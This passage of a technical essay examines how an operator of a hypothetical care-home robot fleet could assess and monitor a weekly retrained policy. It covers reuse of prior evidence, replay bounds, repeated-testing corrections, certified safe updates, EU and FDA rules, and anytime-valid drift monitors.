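Version 12's record is a natural source of prior evidence for version 13. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed CBI for a replacement that its makers believe to be better. Zhao and colleagues give a version in which the assessor states a confidence φ that the new system is no worse than the old one. Applying their formula to hard contacts, with 90% prior confidence in the target for version 12, gives:

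| Clean handovers by version 12 | Confidence that version 13 is no worse | Clean handovers version 13 needs |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 100% | 0 |
| 830 | 99% | 242 |
| 830 | 80% | 2,190 |
| 14,000 | 99% | 0 |
| 14,000 | 80% | 3,434 |
| 28,000 | 99% | 1,395 |

Even a 1% doubt makes new tests necessary after 830 old handovers. With a 20% doubt, version 13 needs more handovers after a clean week from version 12 than a classical test with no prior would require. In the last row, two clean weeks help less than one. A very long clean record suggests that version 12 was nearly perfect, which makes it more likely, under the worst-case prior, that version 13 is worse. An assessor who gets such a result can instead test the new version by itself, but the prior confidence that it meets the target then needs its own justification.

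The first row shows how old evidence misleads. If the operator is certain that version 13 is no worse, no tests are needed. But if version 13's true rate is 1 in 200, it makes about 70 hard contacts in its first week. The operator can judge whether 99% is a fair figure only if somebody has measured how often past retraining made the robot worse.

Old evidence may be worth little even under favourable assumptions. In a driving example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) found that 1,000 clean scenarios from winter could replace only about 120 from summer, although the software had not changed.

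### Estimates that the robot updates while it works

A robot can also update its failure rates during a job and change its plans accordingly. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents two estimators for this. Both produce a range of rates rather than a single one, and a program then checks whether each possible plan meets the safety and energy limits across that range.

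One estimator is designed for events that should happen at most once, such as severe damage. It needs only a few statements of confidence about the event's rate, and it gives a range for that rate whose upper end falls as time passes without the event. In the simplest version, the upper end levels off at ε/θ, where θ is the prior confidence that the rate is below ε. With 90% prior confidence in a rate below one per million hours, the upper end never falls below about 1.1 per million hours.

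The other is for events that happen regularly, such as failed attempts. Its basic formula mixes the old rate with the new count:

estimate = (t₀λ₀ + k) / (t₀ + t)

λ₀ is the prior rate, t₀ is the amount of past operation the prior is equivalent to, and k is the number of events observed during an amount t of new operation. Engineers give ranges for t₀ and λ₀, and the estimator returns the lowest and highest results those ranges produce.

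In a simulated mission, an underwater robot cleaned the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. Before each attempt, it checked that the risk of severe damage was no more than 5% and that it had enough energy. At one chain, it started with eight acceptable plans. It had seven left after the first attempt failed and five after the second failed, and it succeeded on the third. The method requires an expert to model the mission in advance, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of choices.

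A trusted prior is slow to correct when it is wrong. Suppose the fleet applies the second estimator to drops and counts handovers instead of hours. From version 12 the operator sets λ₀ at 2 to 4 drops per 1,000, worth between 1,000 and 14,000 handovers. Version 13 actually drops nine per 1,000:

| Handovers by version 13 | Drops | Estimated range per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
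| 14,000 | 126 | 5.5 to 8.7 |

After a full week, the interval still excludes the true rate, and version 14 is due. The new counts alone would have given an interval of roughly 7.5 to 10.7. For rates that change, the researchers suggest methods that detect the change and reset the estimator. The operator of the invented fleet knows when each release happens, so it can give the old record less weight at that moment instead of waiting to detect the change from the drops.

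## Deciding whether to release an update

Every week, the operator of the hypothetical fleet has a new version of the policy and a record of how the old one performed. Testing version 13 from scratch could take longer than the week it will be in service, but assuming it is as safe as version 12 would make testing pointless. The release decision depends largely on how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

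*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, separates two easily confused decisions: accepting an update and releasing it. An operator accepts an update by keeping it as the starting point for later training, and releases it by permitting it to move a real robot under stated conditions and safeguards, perhaps only in a restricted trial. Gao and colleagues point out that release does not by itself activate a policy on a robot. For example, a care-home robot that has downloaded version 13 should finish its current handover under version 12 before it switches.

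### From a new file to fifty robots

The operator could work in this order:

1. State what changed, including sensors, thresholds and training data as well as the policy's weights.
2. Find the evidence that depended on the changed parts.
3. Repeat the affected tests with the policy, monitor, safeguard and fallback running together.
4. Release the new version in stages.
5. Keep the previous version ready to run.

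Zhou and colleagues list checks for several kinds of change. For the care-home fleet, a similar list might look like this:

| What changed | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Failure rates, error bounds, alarm thresholds | Old and current tasks, with fresh calibration data |
| Camera network | Any detector that uses its output | Missed hazards and false alarms |
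| Arm or gripper | Force limits and stopping distances | Contact force, braking time, sensor errors |
| Monitor or fallback | Tests of the response to a failure | Detection errors, delays, and whether recovery still works |
| Training procedure | The record of how past updates turned out | The trials it runs and the versions it produces |

The last row is easy to overlook. If an engineer stops logging nurse interventions, assisted handovers will look like the policy's own successes, and the next version will learn from them.

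Step 3 matters because parts that pass separately can still fail when combined. Suppose a monitor warns of a bad release 0.5 seconds before version 12 opens the gripper, and the fallback needs 0.3 seconds to lock it shut. Version 13 opens the gripper 0.3 seconds sooner after the same warning signs. The alarm now comes only 0.2 seconds before the gripper opens, which is too late for the fallback to lock it, although neither the monitor nor the fallback has changed.

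In step 4, version 13 might first compute commands on all fifty robots while version 12 stays in control. Five robots could then run version 13 for two days, making 400 handovers with staff nearby. If version 13 caused a hard contact in 1 handover in 100, ten times the operator's limit, there would be a 98% chance of at least one in those two days. The expected number would be four, compared with 40 if the whole fleet had switched at once. Five similar robots should stay on version 12 for comparison. If hard contacts rise in both groups, the cause is probably something in the homes.

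The trial is much less likely to catch a small decline. At 2 hard contacts per 1,000 handovers, twice the limit, it would still record no hard contacts 45% of the time. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 by counting alone, the five robots would need 15 days without a hard contact, and by then version 13 would be two versions out of date.

### Going back to the old version

The previous version has to include its monitor, thresholds and calibration data, because nobody has tested version 12 with version 13's alarm threshold. The operator should also rehearse switching back to it, because a robot that changes policy while holding a glass over someone's lap may be in a position that the old policy never reached.

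Zhou and colleagues note that returning to an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. It also cannot reverse changes in the residents' habits. If they have spent a week learning to take the glass with a light pull, version 12 may hold on longer than they expect. The operator may need to slow the arm and ask staff to supervise handovers for a few days after the rollback.

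### When old evidence carries over

A computer can sometimes show that an old record also applies to a new policy. Suppose the operator has stored everything version 12 of the policy received during a handover, including images, joint positions and the instruction. A computer feeds this record to version 13 one step at a time.

At the first step, both versions receive the same input. If version 13 gives the same command, the robot would have moved in the same way and the resident would have reacted in the same way, so the second input would have been the same too. If the commands match at every step, version 13 would have produced the same rollout, with the same result. Version 13 can therefore fail only in a handover where version 12 would also have failed, or in one where their commands diverge:

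P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(divergence)

Suppose version 12 completed its 14,000 handovers without a hard contact. The upper bound on its hard-contact rate is then 2.1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The operator replays 2,995 randomly chosen handovers through version 13 and finds no divergence, which bounds the divergence rate at 1 in 1,000, also at 95% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives an upper bound on version 13's hard-contact rate of about 1.2 in 1,000, at a joint confidence of at least 90%.

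That sum is slightly above the operator's limit of 1 in 1,000. About 3,800 clean replays would bring it down to the limit, and about 5,000 would do so with a joint confidence of 95%. Replays need computing time but no residents, so they cost far less than the same number of real handovers.

The argument also helps when a few replays diverge, because the operator can concentrate real tests on those situations:

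P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(divergence) × P(new fails | divergence)

If 90 of 3,000 replays diverge, the divergence rate is below 4% with 95% confidence. Staff then stage 149 handovers, drawn at random from the kinds of situation where the versions diverge, and see no hard contact. This bounds the failure rate in such situations at 2%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.8 in 1,000, and the bound on the total failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, at 85% joint confidence. The operator has staged 149 handovers instead of 2,995, but the bound holds only if the staged situations resemble the real ones.

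### Where the replay argument fails

Retraining usually changes every weight a little, so a policy that outputs continuous numbers will almost never repeat a command exactly. A VLA that chooses among 256 intervals for each movement can repeat one, but it has many chances to differ over a whole task. If each one-second burst had a 99.9% chance of matching, a handover of 30 bursts would match throughout only 97% of the time.

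The proof requires identical commands, so allowing a tolerance would require separate evidence that small differences stay small. Suppose version 13 moves the gripper 2 mm farther left than version 12 in each burst. After ten bursts it would be 2 cm off course, unless it corrected the error. The replay can't show whether it would, because the logged images show the gripper where version 12 put it. The operator could require an exact match for the command that opens the gripper and allow a tolerance only for arm movements far from people.

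A flow policy starts each burst from random numbers, so the log has to include those numbers and the replay has to reuse them. Otherwise even version 12 would diverge from its own record. Timing also matters, because if version 13 takes 50 milliseconds longer to compute the same command, the arm moves later and the resident may react differently.

The operator must also exclude the replayed handovers from version 13's training data, because a policy trained to imitate a set of logs will match them more often than it matches new ones. The old bound on version 12's failure rate applies to last week's residents, rooms and objects. If the kitchen changes from tumblers to mugs, that rate may change, so a perfect match with version 12 would be much weaker evidence.

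A version that never diverges from the old one is just as safe but no better, so a useful update must diverge somewhere. The replay argument suits updates that leave most behaviour unchanged, such as one that teaches the robot to open a new cupboard. It provides little evidence about the safety of a retrained policy that moves differently in every handover.

### Fifty-two chances to pass an unsafe policy

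If all 52 candidates in a year were just unsafe, each with a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the probability that at least one passed would be

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

The operator can keep the chance of any such error in the year below 5% by dividing that 5% equally among the year's 52 tests, which allows each about 0.1%. The zero-failure test for a limit of 1 in 1,000 then needs 6,944 handovers per update, almost half the fleet's weekly total, instead of 2,995. The longer test also rejects more good policies. A policy that fails once in 2,000 handovers, half the permitted rate, would pass only 3% of the time, compared with 22% under the shorter test.

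Releasing updates less often reduces the testing required. With 12 updates a year, each needs 5,478 clean handovers, so the annual total falls from about 361,000 to about 66,000.

The 93% is a worst case, since most candidates from a sound training process should be safe. If only five of the 52 were barely unsafe, the ordinary test would have a 23% chance of passing at least one of them. But to rely on the lower figure, the operator would need to know how often retraining produces unsafe versions, and a new training procedure could change that rate.

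Repeated selection also happens within a week. Suppose engineers train ten candidates, each with a true drop rate of 1 in 100, and test each over 299 handovers. The probability that at least one has no drops is about 40%. An operator who sees only that candidate's result will think it is unusually good. Engineers can avoid this mistake by choosing a candidate with one set of tests and judging it with another. Zhou and colleagues add that if test results influence later updates, the operator needs fresh evidence or a statistical correction, even if the developers never see the test cases.

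They also distinguish the risk of passing a bad update from the risk of hurting someone, and apply the union bound to the second. If the probability of a physical violation is at most 0.1% in each weekly round, it is at most 5.2% over the year. Each weekly bound must still hold when earlier results have influenced the update. The count should include violations during trials of versions that the operator later rejects, because those violations are just as harmful.

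### Accepting an update only on strong evidence

Engineers can also build the test into the training method. High Confidence Policy Improvement, a 2015 method that Zhou and colleagues describe, limits the probability of accepting a policy whose average reward is below a chosen threshold. In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers split the old policy's logs into two parts.
2. They use the first part to choose a new policy.
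3. They use the second part to calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's average reward.
4. They accept the new policy only if this bound is above the threshold. Otherwise they keep the old one.

To estimate how the new policy would perform from the old policy's logs, the method weights each rollout by the likelihood ratios of all its decisions, multiplied together:

w = Π π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

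Here π(a | o) is the probability that a policy chooses action a after observation o. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each of 30 logged decisions, the rollout's weight is 1.1³⁰, or about 17, and if it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.04. The effective sample size can therefore shrink quickly. Flow policies also do not directly output π(a | o), which is needed to compute the weights.

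A policy can also earn a high average reward by making many quick deliveries, even if it occasionally injures someone. *Seldonian* methods test limits on unwanted behaviour separately from the reward, and may return no policy if the evidence is too weak. But if the old logs contain no hard contacts, any reweighted estimate of the hard-contact rate is zero, whatever the new policy does, and only the width of the confidence interval indicates that the true rate may be higher.

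### Keeping the weights inside a safe box

Another approach certifies a range of policies before training starts. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, compute a box around the old policy's weights within which every policy chooses safe actions on the old task. Ordinary training then proceeds, but after each step the computer moves any weight that has left the box back to its edge:

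θ = clip(θ̂, θ_old − α, θ_old + α)

The weights after the training step are θ̂, and α sets how far each one may move from its old value.

To certify the box, they list every situation that offers at least one unsafe action. They then pass ranges of weights, instead of single values, through the network to get a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions. If there are m safe actions and this total exceeds m/(m + 1), the most probable action must be safe. If an unsafe action were the most probable, each safe action could be at most as probable as it, so the safe actions could total at most m/(m + 1). With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%. The computer searches for the largest box that stays above the threshold.

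They tested the method on Frozen Lake, in which a simulated agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes. The agents learned one map and then trained on another with the holes in different places. The results back on the first map, over ten training runs, were:

| Method | Dangerous positions with a safe choice | Runs with a safe route | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 1 of 10 | 0.00 |
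| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 6 of 10 | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 10 of 10 | 0.90 |

*Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task, but a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. All three methods reached the goal on the new map in every run. In a second game, where agents had to avoid poisoned apples on a 5 × 5 grid, SafeAdapt earned the same reward on the new task as ordinary training. On Frozen Lake maps of up to 8 × 8 squares, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old map, but at the largest size it did slightly worse on the new one.

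The guarantee covers only the old task, so an agent can obey every rule of the old map and still step into a hole on the new one. The box may also lack a policy that does the new task well. A care-home operator would need to know which actions are unsafe in the new conditions as well as the old.

Softer methods have been used on real robots. Zhou and colleagues report that one method, which combined safety limits with a penalty on changes to important weights, reduced forgetting and kept average safety costs under control in the tested conditions. These measurements do not amount to a safety certificate. They also report a 2026 simulation study in which reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve safety, and stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour sometimes reduced task success.

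### Repairing a proof around a new obstacle

Some updates respond to a change in the room, such as a new armchair on the robot's usual route. An earlier proof that the robot avoids all known furniture would no longer cover the room. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair only the part of the proof near the new obstacle.

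The proof is a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the robot's state x with three properties. B is zero or negative wherever the robot may start, positive wherever it would be unsafe, and satisfies

B(next x) ≤ λB(x)

with λ between 0 and 1. A robot that starts at or below zero can then never reach a positive value, so it never enters an unsafe state. The sign is the opposite of the one in the safety filter, where positive values meant safe.

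The method draws a box around the new obstacle, keeps the old policy and certificate outside it, and repairs the certificate inside in up to three stages:

1. It recalculates only the last layer of the network that represents the certificate, and leaves the policy alone.
2. If that fails, it adjusts the policy inside the box as well.
3. If that also fails, it retrains both inside the box.

A final check confirms that the proof still holds when the robot crosses the edge of the box. The method checks points on a grid and adds a margin to cover the space between them.

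Lv and colleagues tested the repair method on four small control problems, including a swinging pendulum and a car that has to climb a hill. They added five obstacles to each, and the repair succeeded every time. Where retraining from scratch also worked, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average, ranging from about 3.5 times faster for the car to 26 times for another problem. The first pendulum repair took more than 15 minutes, while the next two took less than 90 seconds each. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's.

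They also compared the method with a *shield*, a safeguard that corrects unsafe actions as they arise. On one problem with three obstacles, the repaired system succeeded in all 200 runs and used 96 seconds of computing time, while the shield succeeded in 97% and used 573 seconds. A local repair makes sense for an armchair that stays in place, but a shield is more useful for a wheelchair that passes through once.

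### From small grids to large robot policies

These methods are far from being able to certify a VLA's weekly update. An 8 × 8 map has 64 squares, while one colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains more than 150,000 numbers. Nobody can list every image in which opening the gripper would be unsafe. SafeAdapt's limits also loosen as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box it can certify.

The certificate repair also scales poorly with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, while a seven-joint arm, with 14 variables for position and speed, needs 10²⁸. The method also needs a model of how each action changes the robot's state, and no such model exists for a resident reaching for a glass. Weekly retraining changes the policy everywhere, so there may be no unaffected region whose proof the engineers can reuse.

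These methods could still protect a small part of the robot. For example, a separate network could control when the gripper opens, based on pull, grip width and arm speed. With 20 levels each for pull and grip width and ten for arm speed, there would be 4,000 possible input combinations. Engineers could label every combination at which opening would be unsafe and keep later training inside a certified box. The certificate would not cover sensor errors, such as registering a brush of the sleeve as a pull, but the large VLA could change every week without changing the rule for opening the gripper.

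### Which changes need a new legal assessment

An operator also has to know whether an update legally creates a new product to assess. The European Union's Machinery Regulation calls a physical or digital change a *substantial modification* only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine goes on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
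- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The definition therefore excludes a weekly update that the manufacturer planned. It also excludes an unplanned update that doubles the rate of hard contacts but needs no new protection of the kinds listed. The definition suits physical changes to a factory machine, such as a larger motor, better than changes in a robot's learned behaviour. The manufacturer's other duties still apply, including assessing foreseeable changes in behaviour and keeping the declaration of conformity up to date.

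Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, except a private individual who modifies a machine for their own use. An operator who substantially modifies a robot would have to carry out the conformity assessment and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the robot complies. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect compliance. A dealer who retrains the policy for a customer could therefore become the manufacturer. IBF Solutions reports that one of the groups working on the official guide is discussing the topic of substantial modification.

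Where the law requires a notified body, the manufacturer may choose full quality assurance instead of an examination of one type of machine. The notified body then assesses the manufacturer's system for designing, making and checking the machines. This suits a product with 52 versions a year better, though it depends on whether the release process works.

The AI Act is more explicit about learning. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes are not substantial modifications when the provider set them out at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Other changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose require a new assessment. But this rule no longer applies directly to machinery, and it isn't among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. Medical devices got a more limited exemption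 under the provisional deal of May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), so the rule may matter more for a medical robot.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the move leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific obligations until the delegated act arrives. This slightly overstates the gap, because the Machinery Regulation already limits what self-evolving control systems may do. But the regulation does not specify how precisely a manufacturer should describe a planned update.

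The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed approach of the three. The maker of a medical device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the results meet the plan's criteria. In its guidance, the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify. It also asks the maker to state whether updates will be automatic and whether every device will get the same one.

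| Route | Changes it covers in advance | Who reviews the plan | Does it apply to the invented fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Those the manufacturer foresaw or planned | Nobody, under the definition itself | Yes |
| AI Act | Those the provider set out at the first assessment | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product | Not directly |
| FDA plan | Specific changes with agreed tests | The FDA | Only if the robot is a medical device sold in the US |

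The fleet's manufacturer could borrow the FDA's format without being subject to its rules. A plan might permit weekly retraining for handing over cold drinks in plastic tumblers, but not hot soup. It might also keep the same speed cap and set the number of clean replays and staged handovers required.

Legal thresholds can also discourage useful updates. Under the AI Act, systems on the market before the new deadlines generally have to comply only if their makers significantly modify them (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Critics quoted in the article expect companies to rush products to market. The rule also gives a company a reason to leave a faulty system alone, or to describe a large update as a small one.

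### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

The main reason to freeze learning between releases is to have evidence about the policy in use. A frozen policy has a version number, a test record and a known predecessor, all of which can be lost with continuous learning. Wang and colleagues' robots received new policies in a median of 38 seconds. If the care-home fleet received one every minute of a 16-hour day, it would make about two handovers with each version. That is too few to measure a version's failure rate, so the safety argument would have to rest on fixed safeguards and on limits to what learning can change.

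The case for continuous adaptation is that a robot with a frozen policy keeps making known mistakes. If an update would reduce drops from three to one per 1,000 handovers, each week of delay would lead to about 28 extra drops across the fleet. A frozen policy can also become less safe as residents grow weaker or the home's furniture changes. A single policy for everyone may never suit the resident with the tremor, but a robot that learns how she takes a glass could serve her better within days.

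Operators can get much of this benefit without releasing updates continuously. The policy can learn all week in the data centre while the robots run a fixed version. The operator could also let each robot adapt a few settings, such as how long the gripper waits after a firm pull, within a range that staff have already tested. If every delay from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds is safe with every resident, the robot can choose among them without a new release. This does not extend to the whole VLA, because nobody can test the full range of values that its billions of weights could take.

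For the hypothetical fleet, freezing the policy between releases is the better choice, and monthly releases would be easier to justify than weekly ones. Urgent restrictions should not have to wait for the next release. If staff see a robot nearly hit someone, the operator should be able to withdraw a task or lower the speed cap the same day. Someone should still watch the first handovers at the lower speed, because a resident who expects a faster arm may lean forward to meet it.

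## Monitoring the robot after release

Version 13 has passed its release tests and is now handing out drinks in every home. Those tests may stop applying at any time, so the operator needs *monitors*, procedures that run during operation and test whether a stated assumption or failure rate still holds. Failure detectors and fallbacks on the robot must handle a single handover that is going wrong, while monitors check for changes across many handovers and help the operator decide whether the fleet should keep operating.

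### What to record and who has to label it

| Signal | Example | Does a person have to label it? | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images, weight of the cup | No | Within seconds |
| Uncertainty scores | Disagreement between two policies | No | Within seconds |
| Safeguard interventions | The safety filter slows the arm | Only to judge whether it was necessary | Count in seconds, judgement in days |
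| Requests for help | "Which glass do you mean?" | Only to check the answer | Count in seconds, check in days |
| Near misses | The gripper comes within 30 cm of a face | Sometimes | Seconds to days |
| Harm | A spill, a bruise, the wrong drink | Usually | Minutes to days, or never |
| Assumptions behind earlier tests | Seated residents, plastic tumblers, an accurate wrist sensor | Partly | Seconds for a version number, weeks for a worn sensor |

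The signals that arrive fastest are the least closely tied to harm. Staff have to spend time labeling whether something went wrong, especially at the start. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a failure detector for a robot arm that required people to watch the whole first round of deployment to label its training data.

If staff in the hypothetical fleet can label 200 of the 2,000 daily handovers, a test that needs 2,300 labelled outcomes takes 11.5 days. By then the version that prompted the test is out of service. Staff also have to choose the 200 at random, because a sample of only the handovers that looked odd would not show the overall failure rate. Hard contacts are easier to monitor than spills or bruises, since a force sensor can record them in every handover.

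### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

Checking the data repeatedly causes false alarms in monitoring, just as it causes false passes in release tests. If the operator tests each day's hard contacts separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30% in a week and 79% in 30 days, even if nothing has changed.

Testing the running total every evening has the same flaw. The results overlap from day to day, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they don't stop. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the false-alarm probability can reach 100% if the testing never ends. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school trial with 100 looks at the results. The ordinary test gave a false positive in 37.6% of the simulations, compared with about 2% for tests designed for repeated looks.

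Such tests, called *anytime-valid*, let the user stop at any moment, even one not planned in advance (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024).

### A bet against the safety claim

The running score that can pass a new version early also works as an alarm. The operator's limit is 1 hard contact in 1,000 handovers, and the operator now bets that the rate has risen to 3 in 1,000:

1. The score starts at 1.
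2. After each hard contact, the operator multiplies it by 0.003/0.001, or 3.
3. After each handover without one, the operator multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998.
4. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 1

so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. *Ville's inequality* states that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The operator can therefore check the score after every handover and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true rate is lower, the bets lose money on average and the limit still holds.

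If the rate has risen to 3 in 1,000, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.003 ln 3 + 0.997 ln(0.997/0.999) ≈ 0.0013

per handover. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 2,300 handovers and 7 hard contacts. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| True rate per 1,000 | Average handovers before the alarm | Time for the fleet | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
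| 2 | 15,200 | 7.6 days | 380 days |
| 3 | 2,300 | 1.2 days | 58 days |
| 10 | 330 | 0.2 days | 8 days |

The true averages are 10% to 20% higher, because the last contact usually raises the score somewhat above 20. For a rate of 3 in 1,000, the average is closer to 2,600 handovers and 8 contacts.

The score grows on average only if the true rate is above about 1.8 in 1,000, so this monitor will probably never raise an alarm for a version with a rate of 1.5 in 1,000, even though that rate exceeds the operator's limit. The operator could use a second score to bet on a smaller rise, and raise the alarm when the average of the two scores reaches 20. The average of two fair bets is also fair, so the 5% limit still holds.

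### The cost of a quiet week

These delays assume that the rate of hard contacts rises just as the score starts. The score falls while the robots are behaving well, and after a week at exactly 1 hard contact in 1,000 handovers it will typically be down to about three millionths. If the rate then triples, the score will take about 12,000 more handovers to reach 20, or six days instead of one.

Restarting the score at each weekly release helps, although 52 restarts a year could produce up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average. Restarting does not help if the trouble starts midweek. After four trouble-free days, a single score would need about 7,900 more handovers to raise an alarm, and the next version would be released before then.

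The operator can instead divide the starting stake of 1 into seven equal parts and start one each morning. If the rate triples on the fifth morning, the part that starts then has lost nothing. It has to grow from 1/7 to 20, which takes about 3,800 handovers, or just under two days. The alarm depends on the total of all seven parts, so the false-alarm limit stays at 5%.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, developed a full version of this idea that starts a new part after every observation. They tested it on a stream of photographs that became corrupted, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the signal. When the corruption began after 8,000 clean photographs, their method typically detected it within 51 more photographs, compared with 245 for an earlier method.

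They also proved that if a monitor limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the quiet period. An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can instead use a monitor that controls the average time between them, and its delay need not grow.

### Betting on ranks instead of failures

Hard contacts are too rare for quick detection. A *conformal test martingale* bets on something that every handover provides, such as the error in the predicted position of the resident's hand. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for the score in a fair game.)

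The monitor ranks each new error among the old ones. Let p be the share of errors at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the new handovers are exchangeable with the old, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To bet that errors are growing, the operator multiplies the score by 1.5 − p. A large error with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a small one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1.

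Suppose residents start stretching for their glasses, and every new error is larger than at least 30% of the old ones. The score would reach 20 after about 25 handovers, which the fleet makes in less than an hour.

If each new error joins the comparison set, errors from after the change soon make later ones look ordinary (*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, 2026). A fixed comparison set avoids this, but it is only a sample, so p may be distributed slightly unevenly even when nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues correct for this by deducting a small amount from the return on every bet.

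A more basic problem is that a change in the errors may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that conformal martingales do not generally separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In one of their simulations, most of the martingales also missed a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. The paper proposed tracking the model's error rate directly, which ties the alarm more closely to harm but requires labelled outcomes.

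### Which shifts require action

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the speed of the martingales while avoiding needless alarms. Their system builds on weighted conformal prediction and runs two monitors, one that checks only the inputs and one that checks the prediction errors. When the input monitor detects a shift, the error monitor begins to reweight the old records. If the weights account for the new errors, the robot can carry on with adjusted bounds; otherwise, the error monitor raises an alarm.

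| Input monitor | Weighted error monitor | Likely cause | Example in the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No detected change | An ordinary week |
| Detects a shift | Quiet | A shift that reweighting can handle | More approaches from the right |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | Inputs too unfamiliar for reweighting | A new building with dim corridors |
| Quiet | Alarm | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes | Residents have learned to tug |

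Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular data and images, but not on robots. In data from a medical spending survey, they introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though its bounds held more often than before. WATCH narrowed its bounds, kept to the 90% target and raised no alarm. In a test with images at three increasing levels of brightness, it raised an alarm only for the most severe change.

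They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, with the false-alarm probability limited to 1%:

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was three to nearly five times faster than the error-rate method by Podkopaev and Ramdas. It was no faster than an ordinary martingale, but it raises fewer needless alarms.

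Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem by adding a missing assumption, that new data may depend on which cases came earlier but not on their order. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments. The assumption could fail in a care home, because a resident the robot startled this morning may behave differently from one it startled a month ago.

Like adaptive conformal inference, the error monitor requires the outcome of each prediction. A shift that does not worsen hand predictions may still harm the resident. For example, WATCH would not detect that the robot had started bringing people the wrong drinks if the robot still predicted their hands correctly.

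### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A safety argument usually rests on several assumptions, some of which matter only part of the time. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. One assumption is that the vehicle accurately measures its distance to obstacles, which matters only when the vehicle has detected one. The researchers write the assumptions and the conditions under which they matter as a logical formula. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and the estimates are combined according to the formula.

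For a handover, the formula might require that the wrist sensor is accurate and, if a hand is near the gripper, that the predicted hand position is within its bound. Suppose the monitors give these assumptions probabilities of 95% and 90%. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. If the operator doesn't know how they are related, they can conclude only that this probability is between 85% and 90%, provided both estimates are accurate.

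Averaging is riskier. With estimates of 99% and 20%, the average is about 60%, although the probability that both assumptions hold cannot exceed 20%.

Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of combining two monitors in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. One system was a simulated car that had to climb a hill, and the other was the underwater vehicle. The expected calibration errors, measured against whether the system actually stayed safe or reached its goal, were:

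| Method | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two single monitors | 0.241 | 0.111 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
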